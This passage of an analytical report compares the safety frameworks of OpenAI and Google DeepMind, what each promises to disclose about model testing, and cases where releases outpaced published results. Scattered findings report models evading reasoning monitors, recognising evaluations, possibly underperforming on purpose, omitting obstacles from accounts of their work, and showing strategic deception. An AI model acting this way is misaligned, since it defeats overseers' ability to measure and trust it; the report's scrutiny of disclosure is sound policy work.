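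His broadest objection was that OpenAI does not specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI must tell the public about safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but it has published no measure of what is sufficient, so readers can find out which safeguards it used but have no standard for judging them. An appendix to the framework gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, but the list is explicitly not definitive.

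### "Covered" and "major" deployments

Under section 3.2 of version 2, OpenAI must test any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks at that threshold. OpenAI calls these "covered deployments". The general rule covers fewer updates as OpenAI completes more Safeguards Reports. For example, if a report already addresses biological risks at the High level, OpenAI must test an update for biological risks only if the update could plausibly reach Critical or the report no longer addresses those risks adequately.

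The framework gives four examples of covered deployments: every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, agents that substantially advance the capability frontier (including "significant agents deployed only internally"), major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI will also test a checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development, if it expects the model could pose a severe risk before release. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides.

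OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, scores suggesting that a model may have reached High or Critical. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the SAG, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. If the model needs protections, staff compile a Safeguards Report covering the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and what risk remains.

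A Capabilities Report should therefore exist before any covered deployment begins, including one inside the company, so OpenAI could publish the results on the first day of deployment. But section 5.2, on publication, sets no deadline and applies to "major" deployments, not "covered" ones.

OpenAI made a broader promise in the April 2025 launch post, saying it would "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release", as it had for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The word "with" suggests publication at launch, although the first users of deep research had access before its system card appeared. The list also suggests that OpenAI used "frontier model" broadly, since o3-mini was a small model and Operator was an agent that used a web browser. But OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card the day before the post.

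| Covered by section 3.2 | Does section 5.2 promise results? | Does the launch post promise them? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model that OpenAI releases | Yes, if the deployment is "major" | Yes |
| Significant agent for internal use only | Unclear | No, because there is no release |
| Existing model with a major change in deployment, such as open weights | Unclear | Unclear, because the model is not new |
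| Update or distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) with an unexpectedly large gain | Unclear | Only if it counts as a frontier model |
| Checkpoint under development | No | No |

An internal deployment could count as "major" under section 5.2. OpenAI could argue that the word only separates important deployments from trivial ones, and the section's stated purpose supports a wide reading. OpenAI publishes results to increase "public awareness of the state of frontier AI capabilities", and for that the public would need to know about an internal agent that substantially advances the frontier. OpenAI has also broadened its use of "deployment". The beta defined it as releasing technology "for external impact", but version 2 refers to agents "deployed only internally".

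But if OpenAI had meant to publish results for every covered deployment, it could have used that term again. Its choice of "major" instead suggests a smaller group. The SAG settles doubts about whether a deployment is covered, but the framework gives nobody the specific job of deciding whether one is major, so that question falls to OpenAI's leadership, which makes all final decisions.

The launch post only partly fills this gap. Employees can report potential violations of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate them. If OpenAI released a frontier model without publishing its findings, it would break the post's promise, but it could still call the deployment minor and claim to have followed the framework.

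### How far practice goes beyond the promise

In autumn 2026, OpenAI published documents on several deployments that section 5.2 does not clearly cover. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. A week later, it added another appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents were a new way to deploy an existing model, and neither promise clearly requires a report for that kind of change.

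OpenAI also published documents for updated models. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) came out on 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, came out on 26 October. *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a specialised model for the life sciences, followed on 30 October. It has sections on all three Tracked Categories and on limiting access to trusted users.

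OpenAI also records changes to published cards. Six days after releasing Astra, it added to what the card said about the limits of its alignment tests, explaining that observing no failures did not show reliability in other situations. On 22 September it corrected results from a health test that it had run with the wrong settings. The framework does not require OpenAI to make these corrections or keep the change log.

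OpenAI disclosed its most serious finding about Astra before releasing the model. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on expert assessments and internal tests over the preceding few days. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI released the model and its system card two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

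Section 5.2 did not require this warning, because OpenAI had not yet released Astra and the section has no separate rule for a model that reaches Critical, the framework's highest danger level. The omission is odd, since OpenAI must have safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if it doesn't plan to deploy it. If OpenAI cancelled the release of such a model, it would not have clearly promised to tell anyone outside the company.

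In version 2, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had yet to define adequate safeguards for that level, and the framework called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had done so. When Astra reached Critical, OpenAI described its new protections in the September post and the system card, including encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all its work with tools, and alignment tests the model had to pass before internal use. The post still linked to the 2025 announcement. Outsiders could not compare these measures with a standard that OpenAI had set before it had a Critical model.

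OpenAI's practice has done least to make up for its weak promise when it deploys models internally. The Astra card has a section on the model's use inside OpenAI, but OpenAI published it on the day of the public release. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High for AI self-improvement, the threshold for a model whose effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI described it as the first such model that it was "deploying externally", which leaves open whether a model for internal use had reached the threshold earlier. If one had, the framework would have required a Capabilities Report and stronger security, but no public document unless OpenAI considered the deployment major.

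### What a disclosure must contain

When section 5.2 applies, OpenAI must publish the scope of its testing, capability evaluations for each Tracked Category, and its reasoning for the deployment decision. It must also publish any other decisive context about the model's development or capabilities. If the model has crossed a High threshold, OpenAI must add information about its safeguards. The requirement to report on every category is useful because it covers those in which the model crossed no threshold.

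OpenAI must publish "information about" its results, but it does not have to publish the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report. It may redact or summarise this information "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The phrase "such as" allows for other reasons, and OpenAI need not mark or explain what it removes. Anthropic, by contrast, must now disclose the existence of every redaction in a Risk Report.

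Version 2 contains two further promises. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but it must publicly acknowledge the change and share information to show that its safeguards are still more protective than the competitor's. For models at High, OpenAI must periodically publish a summary of security findings and of the main measures from security audits. The first promise would apply even if OpenAI launched nothing, but neither has a deadline.

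### Checking the GPT-6.2 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a good test of these requirements because it covers a flagship launch, which is a major deployment under any interpretation. OpenAI published it on 17 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, so OpenAI kept the launch post's promise to publish findings "with" each release.

| Section 5.2 requires | What the card contains | Did OpenAI comply? |
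|---|---|---|
| Scope of testing | Descriptions of tests, many sorted by the threshold they help to assess | Yes |
| Evaluations for each Tracked Category | Separate sections on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement | Yes |
| Reasoning for the deployment decision | Threshold determinations, followed by the safeguards OpenAI applied | Yes, at least in outline |
| Other decisive context | A section on internal deployment and an overview that includes unfavourable results | Outsiders cannot tell |
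| Safeguards for models beyond High | Threat models, safety training, jailbreak tests and security controls | Yes |

The card describes the scope of testing in detail. Biological capabilities take up pages 7 to 22, and Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, found several tests there that he had not seen before. In one, called Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the results will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Another test, by Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Readers can see what OpenAI tried to measure, but outsiders cannot rerun a test that depends on private data.

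The results are also specific enough for critics to question OpenAI's conclusions. OpenAI determined that both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, but that only Astra reached High for self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that scores had fallen slightly on the High-level biology tests and risen slightly overall on the Critical-level ones. He doubted that the models deserved a Critical rating in biology but was not confident that they didn't. One of his worries was that a model might deliberately underperform when it recognised a test, in which case even a complete table of scores would understate the danger.

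For biology, OpenAI separates tests for High from tests for Critical. The section on self-improvement has headings for High and for "additional informational assessments", but no group of tests for Critical. Now that Astra has passed the High threshold, readers will mainly want to know how far it is from Critical, which OpenAI defines partly as fully automated AI research. Leaving out a Critical group still complies with Section 5.2, which requires evaluations for each category but not for each threshold.

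OpenAI's reasoning for deciding to deploy is harder to assess. Where it announces its determinations, OpenAI adds that it has applied its "strongest safeguards yet". That compares the new safeguards with older ones, but the test under the framework is whether they sufficiently minimise the risk. The later sections on threats and safeguards help readers judge that. However, section 5.2 does not require OpenAI to publish the SAG's recommendation or say whether the leadership followed it. The leadership can also decide without the SAG, so OpenAI could publish its reasons for a launch without revealing that its own advisers had objected.

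Only OpenAI knows which other facts were decisive. Its overview includes several unfavourable findings. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. It also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests and showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that the model had reached High for self-improvement "rather than dodging". OpenAI deserves credit for this candour, but it doesn't prove that the overview includes every decisive fact.

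SecureBio, an outside tester, later added some detail about the safeguards in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which describes biological tests on several versions of the model. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the launch. It found that an early version, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

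OpenAI describes a more general problem in its overview of the card, where it says it adjusted both models' refusals of high-risk requests after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well. SecureBio published its own account on 2 December, 15 days after the launch. Section 5.2 provides for outside testing of safeguards in some cases, but it does not require OpenAI to publish the testers' reports and sets no deadline for making their findings public.

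## What does Google DeepMind promise to publish, and when?

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) do not promise to publish anything about test results, though Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks do. Google does publish results, and its report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long. But outsiders have to rely on a web page, past reports and an emailed statement to *Fortune* magazine to infer when it will publish.

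### A clause about governments

Google DeepMind's safety page lists four versions of the framework, from May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. Version 1.0 covered severe risks in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's summary in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Version 2.0 covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote when it launched version 2.0 that it had already used the framework in evaluating models such as Gemini 2.0.

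Versions 3.0 (2025) and 3.1 (2026) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* have nearly identical "Disclosures" sections. These cover models that have reached a Critical Capability Level, the framework's main danger threshold. If the company assesses that such a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". The information may include the model's characteristics, the design and results of the tests, and plans for reducing the risk. Google DeepMind "may also consider" telling other outside organisations. Neither version mentions telling the public.

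Even Google DeepMind's promise to governments is weak. The company says only that it aims to share information with them if it concludes that the model crossed the threshold, that the safeguards leave a material risk, and that sharing the information would make frontier AI safer. It sets no deadline and doesn't name which authority would receive the information.

The word "unmitigated" probably excludes most released models. Google DeepMind may release a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level only after an internal governance body has judged the remaining risk acceptable, so in the company's view a newly released model should pose no unmitigated and material risk. The clause would matter more if safeguards failed after launch, or if the company built a dangerous model and did not release it.

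It is harder to predict how the clause would apply to an in-house model. The framework requires deployment safeguards against misuse only for external releases, so employees could be using a model that has dangerous hacking abilities and few such safeguards. A critic could call that risk unmitigated, and Google DeepMind could reply that outsiders can't access the model and that the company's security protects the weights. The framework lets the company decide whether the risk counts as unmitigated.

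Google DeepMind also assesses its own adherence to the framework when it reviews the policy, at least once a year. The findings go to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and the company doesn't have to publish them. In version 3.0, the company promised to update the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promises only to review it that often.

### What each threshold sets off

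A Critical Capability Level (CCL) is a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind defines each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. For example, a model reaches the cyber CCL if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

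Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below a CCL as a warning that a model could reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. If they find that the model is still far from the CCL and its risks are acceptable, the plan may include changing the threshold. Google DeepMind doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company about the warning or the change.

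In version 3.1, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is "significant but not severe". One TCL covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this second level if it can understand its own circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough that it might significantly undermine human control. A member of GovAI, writing in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed TCLs because they require action before a risk becomes severe, but criticised the framework for not explaining how significant CBRN harm differs from severe harm.

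| Threshold | What Google DeepMind must do internally | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Analyse how close the model is to the CCL and prepare a response plan | None |
| TCL | Assess the remaining risk and apply proportionate safeguards | None |
| CCL | Assess the remaining risk, make a formal safety case and consider stronger security | An aim to inform governments if the risk is unmitigated and material; nothing to the public |

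Once a model reaches the stealth TCL, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment, including in high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research. If Google published these assessments, they would partly overlap with Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the GovAI analyst suggested that Google could publish something similar to those reports.

The analyst also found that the governance section lacked detail. Google DeepMind mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. At Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders at least know which people or bodies decide.

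### "Once per model family"

Google DeepMind says on its safety page that its safety reports contain "the full results from our evaluations and mitigation plans" and that its model cards contain summaries. This statement describes the company's practice but doesn't commit it to a deadline or specify which models get a full report. After the April 2026 update to the framework, the page listed one report, for Gemini 3 Pro.

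Google has also made broader public promises. Fortune (2025) cites a G7 code of conduct under which developers publicly report their advanced systems' capabilities and limitations, much as they promised to do at Seoul. Google's clearest statement of which models get a full report came in April 2025, when critics were attacking its late and brief model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a spokesperson said that Google would release a more complete safety report "once per model family". The company added that it would publish a detailed technical report when it made the final version of that family fully available.

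Under that approach, people may use a preview of a model well before the full report appears, if the report comes only with the final version. In a submission to the OECD, Google (2025) describes releasing models in stages, starting with internal testing, then trusted testers outside the company, then a small portion of its users.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that under this approach Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for jobs such as coding or cybersecurity. These versions can behave very differently from the model they come from.

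Results from the Gemini 2.5 family support Bankston's concern. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but a variant, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, was the first to reach the one for CBRN weapons. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL itself, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. A report on 2.5 Pro alone would not have included Deep Think's CBRN result. Google can put a variant's results in a model card, but the spokesperson did not promise that in the statement.

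The framework's rules for testing variants are more demanding than this publishing practice. Google DeepMind must fully assess a new frontier model before first deploying it externally, unless the release is low-risk, such as one to a small number of trusted testers. It also checks later versions for new abilities after post-training, which refines a model after its main training run. Under version 3.0 of the framework, a meaningful new ability or a material improvement in performance required another full assessment. Version 3.1 requires one only if the company also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

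A point release could therefore be clearly better than its predecessor without needing a full assessment. Even if Google DeepMind does reassess it, the once-per-family approach does not require the company to publish a new report on the results.

### The Gemini 3 Pro report

Google DeepMind published a 25-page report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the month it released the model. It concluded that the model had not reached any CCL and that its risks were acceptable for deployment.

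| Domain | Main result for Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold reached? | CCL reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Accurate answers, but rarely new or detailed enough to help an attacker much | No | No |
| Cybersecurity | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges from an older set and 0 of 13 from a newer one | Yes | No |
| Harmful manipulation | More persuasive than written arguments, but no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | No |
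| Machine learning research | Better than Gemini 2.5 models, especially on two tasks | No | No |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges | Not stated | No |

Each challenge in the older cyber set tests a single skill, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a cautious way to score a dangerous ability because it detects rare successes. A model with a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 78% chance of solving it within 75 independent attempts.

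Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from six for Gemini 2.5 models. Some of the improvement may have come from changes to the test, since Gemini 3 Pro had extra tools, including web search. It found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, but Google DeepMind's experts counted both as solved because they thought it could probably have solved them in the intended way.

The newer challenges simulate complete attacks, in which a model has to explore a network, break in and then move further through it. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, and this was Google DeepMind's main evidence that the model remained below the CCL. But the company published less detail about these challenges than about its other tests. It called the new results preliminary and hoped to report more later.

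The CBRN finding is difficult to compare with earlier ones. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed Deep Think on a test of planning gene-cloning experiments, yet it did not reach the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached. Google DeepMind had since changed its method and considered the new version "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The change may well be an improvement, since a model can score highly on biology questions without being much use to an attacker. However, in the report the company didn't state either threshold as a number or reassess Deep Think under the new method, so readers can't tell whether Deep Think would still have triggered the alert.

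Google DeepMind recruited 610 people online to test manipulation. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while others read flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Researchers then measured changes in opinion and whether participants would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google DeepMind found no evidence that this made it more effective.

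For machine learning research, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, allowing it a total of 32 hours on each. The model roughly doubled the scores of Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks but remained substantially below the alert threshold overall. Google DeepMind inferred from this that the model could not yet substantially speed up AI progress. Under its framework, the company can also consider how much AI is speeding up its own research. That would be more direct evidence, but the report doesn't include any.

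Outside groups tested the model in every domain. Google DeepMind summarised their findings itself and did not name the groups. Its phrase "third party evaluator(s)" also leaves unclear how many worked on each risk. Google (2025) had told the OECD that outside evaluators report their results to the internal team and governance groups, so Google DeepMind's summary may be all that the public sees of their work.

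The summaries include some unfavourable results. Outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind responded that this was unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness. In the radiological and nuclear tests, evaluators rated the model's potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four levels.

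The outside groups tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's own staff also used an earlier version for the full CBRN and misalignment tests. The company said that the final version was not materially more capable, and it ran limited extra CBRN tests as a precaution. It didn't publish how large the difference was or how large a difference it would have considered material.

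The report is weaker on safeguards than on capabilities. Google DeepMind lists filters, training and other protections, and says that internal and external teams continually try to defeat them, but it gives no success rates. It attributes the approval of the launch to "Google's internal decision making processes" without naming a person or committee. It also doesn't disclose when employees began using the model or whether it withheld any results. Given these omissions, the safety page's claim to provide "full results" seems overstated.

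### Gemini 4

Google covered much more when it released the first Gemini 4 model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon". Google opened it to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, with a second post by Kavukcuoglu. Two hours later, it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a post on its safety work.

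The full results are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. Its cover is dated October 2026, with no day, so readers can't tell from the document alone whether it was available at launch. If the month is right, it was published no more than 18 days after the general release.

The Argon report is more than 90 pages long, over three times the length of the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has separate assessments against CCLs and TCLs, and sections on outside testing for each type of misuse. About eight pages cover safeguards against misuse, including tests of how well they resist jailbreaks. The report also has a section on whether the model recognised CBRN tests and deliberately underperformed on them.

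Google also examines how AI affects its own research, which the Gemini 3 Pro report did not cover. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Other sections assess the risk of losing control of the model and the model's tendency to cheat on tasks or exceed its instructions.

Google released three more Gemini 4 models over the next five weeks. It introduced Carbon, which it called its "strongest model", on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and made it generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). It introduced Hydrogen, a fast, cheaper model, on 12 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*) and Neon, a mid-range model, on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

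Argon is the only Gemini 4 model with a full safety report that is easy to find, though Google may have covered the others in model cards or less prominent documents. One report for four models would fit the "once per model family" statement. That autumn, OpenAI instead added appendices and addenda to its GPT-6 Astra card as it released related models.

Relying on Argon's report would be more reasonable for Hydrogen than for Carbon. Hydrogen is a model for everyday tasks, and if it is less capable than Argon in every dangerous area, a long report on it might add little. Neon is harder to judge because, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, a business directory entry, Google was also preparing a security-focused variant that would go first to trusted defenders. Bankston had worried about this kind of specialised version.

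Carbon is stronger than the model in the report, and Google promoted it for cybersecurity, one of the areas in which the framework sets CCLs. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* records the scores that Google published at launch, including 54.8% on the ExploitGym test with the model's guardrails off. Customers can use these scores to compare products, but the scores don't show whether Carbon reached the cyber CCL or how Google made its decision. The gain over Argon seems large enough to meet the framework's first condition for a new full assessment. The second condition depends on what Google believed about its existing case for accepting the risk.

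Google first gave Carbon to a subset of cyber defenders through the Fairwind Program, its early-access program for trusted partners. The framework's exception for low-risk releases might have allowed this early access before a full assessment, but it would not have covered the general release on 10 November. Carbon was also in the US government's voluntary programme for testing models before release, so officials may have seen results that Google has not published.

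## When did testing run without timely publication?

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model in the world at the time, without publishing anything about its safety tests. It became the best-known case of a developer testing a model and making the public wait for the results. Critics have since made similar complaints about other Google models and several of OpenAI's, though Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon appeared within weeks of that model's general release. The companies have usually replied that they did the testing and that a report was not yet due or not required. Anyone can check when a report came out, but in most of these cases outsiders have only the developer's word that the tests ran before release.

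### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April, a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had done "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). If so, Google had test results on the day of release. The spokesperson didn't say whether the tests covered the dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that Google's Frontier Safety Framework addresses.

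Google had promised in the 2023 White House commitments to report on significant public releases, which Nolan and Kahn thought almost certainly included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had also made related promises in the G7 code of conduct and at the Seoul summit.

The timeline below combines dates from PauseAI, the campaign group that led the criticism, with reporting by *Fortune* and TIME.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
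|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model and calls it "experimental" |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells *Fortune* that it has tested the model and that a report is coming |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short model card for a "preview" version, which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model |
| 28 April | 34 | Google adds a 17-page document with results of specific evaluations and mentions outside testers without naming them |
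| Late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | 157 | PauseAI publishes a letter in which 60 UK parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its promises |

The first card was short as well as late. Kahn and Nolan counted six pages and TIME counted eight, with only a brief section on safety tests. Experts quoted by Dataconomy (2025) noted that it did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, so readers could not tell whether Google had run the tests that its own policy required. One of them, Peter Wildeford, said this made it impossible to verify Google's public commitments. Google had also published results late before. Another of the experts, Thomas Woodside, pointed out that it had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

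Google included more useful information in the 28 April document, nearly five weeks after people began using the model. It had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but did not consider them dangerous yet.

When the first card came out, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology suggested two explanations for the delay. Google might not have finished its safety tests before releasing the model, and might still not have finished them. Or it might have finished them and adopted a new policy of withholding results until the model was available to all users. Only the second would be a failure of publication rather than of testing. Google's statements to journalists fit the second explanation better, but they came from the company under criticism and were too general to rule out the first.

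### The letter from UK lawmakers

The signatories of the August letter included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They asked Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible;
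- publish safety evaluation reports on a set timeline for every future release;
- name the government agencies and other outside parties that test each model, and give the exact dates of their testing.

A Google spokesperson denied any breach, saying that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. The spokesperson said that Google's models went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

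Google also told TIME that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it on 25 March, so the institute's tests could not have influenced the decision to release it. Google named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had not named any of them in its technical reports, according to PauseAI, and journalists had been asking about government testing since April.

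Some critics inferred that the other testers probably didn't have access before release either, but that doesn't follow, because a company can make different arrangements with a contractor and a government. Google could easily have settled the question by publishing the dates of access.

### Did Google break a promise?

Google's strongest defence is that the Seoul commitments set no deadline for publishing results. They require a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be transparent about how it does so. A company that tests in March and reports in April has met both requirements. The White House text sets no deadline either.

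Critics reply that people reasonably take a promise to inform the public to mean informing them while the information is still useful. If Google had wanted more time, they argue, it could have promised a report within, say, two months of each release. Leaving out the date let it get credit for a strong promise while staying free to publish late. The critics seem right about what Google should have done, but their argument doesn't show that Google broke the commitment as written.

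A launch-day deadline might also make safety staff rush their evaluations or neglect more important work, so a deadline of one month after release might lead to better reports. Google would have met that deadline with its first card, published after 22 days, but missed it with the detailed results, published after 34. Google was slow, though not by many months, and its first card had too little detail to be of much use.

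The accusation about outside testers is stronger. Google could have kept its Seoul promise to explain the role of governments by saying that no government had tested the model before release. It declined to answer when *Fortune* asked, and did not answer until August.

### What counts as an "experimental" release?

On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. Doshi said that Google used such releases to make a model available in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that the company would publish a card at the production launch describing the tests it had already run. By that standard, the card of 16 April was early, because Google was still calling the model a preview.

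Days before Doshi's interview, Google had made the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". A person looking for help with a cyberattack could use that version as easily as a final one. Staged release is a sensible practice, and Google would have had less to explain if it had given the model only to a few hundred testers.

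In the letter, published by PauseAI (2025), the lawmakers argued that calling a publicly accessible model experimental "does not absolve Google" of its obligations. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and one of the signatories, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. The comparison fits only if Google had not tested the model properly, which Google denies. The lawmakers' argument about the label does not depend on how well Google tested the model, because the public was already exposed to whatever risks it posed.

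The label also made the delay hard to measure. If a card is due when a model leaves its experimental stage, the company controls when the card becomes late. The lawmakers' definition would remove that control, since anyone can see when a model becomes publicly accessible.

### Deep research

A few weeks before Google's case, in February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The company said it had done "rigorous safety testing", but it didn't publish the system card until 22 days after release, according to TIME. Google took the same number of days to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

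Bankston found such delays particularly disappointing because the companies had "voluntarily committed to the U.S. and the world" to produce these reports. OpenAI's defence is better than Google's in one respect. OpenAI had told users that the card was coming and had linked it to the expansion of access, so outsiders could check whether it kept its word. But the first users still had to rely on OpenAI's assurance about the tests for about three weeks.

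### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a technical safety report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, scored higher on many benchmarks. The next day, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release, and it could exclude GPT-4.1 from that promise because of this classification.

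OpenAI's explanation did not make clear whether the company had tested GPT-4.1 for dangerous capabilities. The company compared the model with its other products but reported no result. Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, though at levels low enough for release. It was therefore unknown whether GPT-4.1 had crossed a threshold.

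OpenAI's reasoning has some merit. If a company has tested a stronger model and found it safe enough, a weaker one will usually be safe enough too, and a long report on it might not tell the public much. OpenAI did publish a safety report for o3 and o4-mini, the models that supposedly made a GPT-4.1 report unnecessary, when it released them on 16 April. However, customers had already had access to GPT-4.1 for two days.

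Treating "frontier" as a single threshold can also miss a model that is weaker on most benchmarks but stronger in one dangerous area, which only test results would reveal. Under OpenAI's approach, a company with one excellent model could also exempt everything else it releases, however capable those models are by the previous year's standards.

OpenAI now publishes more about its secondary models. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum, dated 29 October 2026, for a single update to GPT-6 Luna. The company probably no longer considers a new model family like GPT-4.1 too minor for its own card.

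### OpenAI's Pro models

The "Pro" versions of some OpenAI models take much longer to answer and cost far more. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) report in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that the card OpenAI published for the March launch covers only the standard version, GPT-5.4 Thinking. They could not find safety results for either Pro model.

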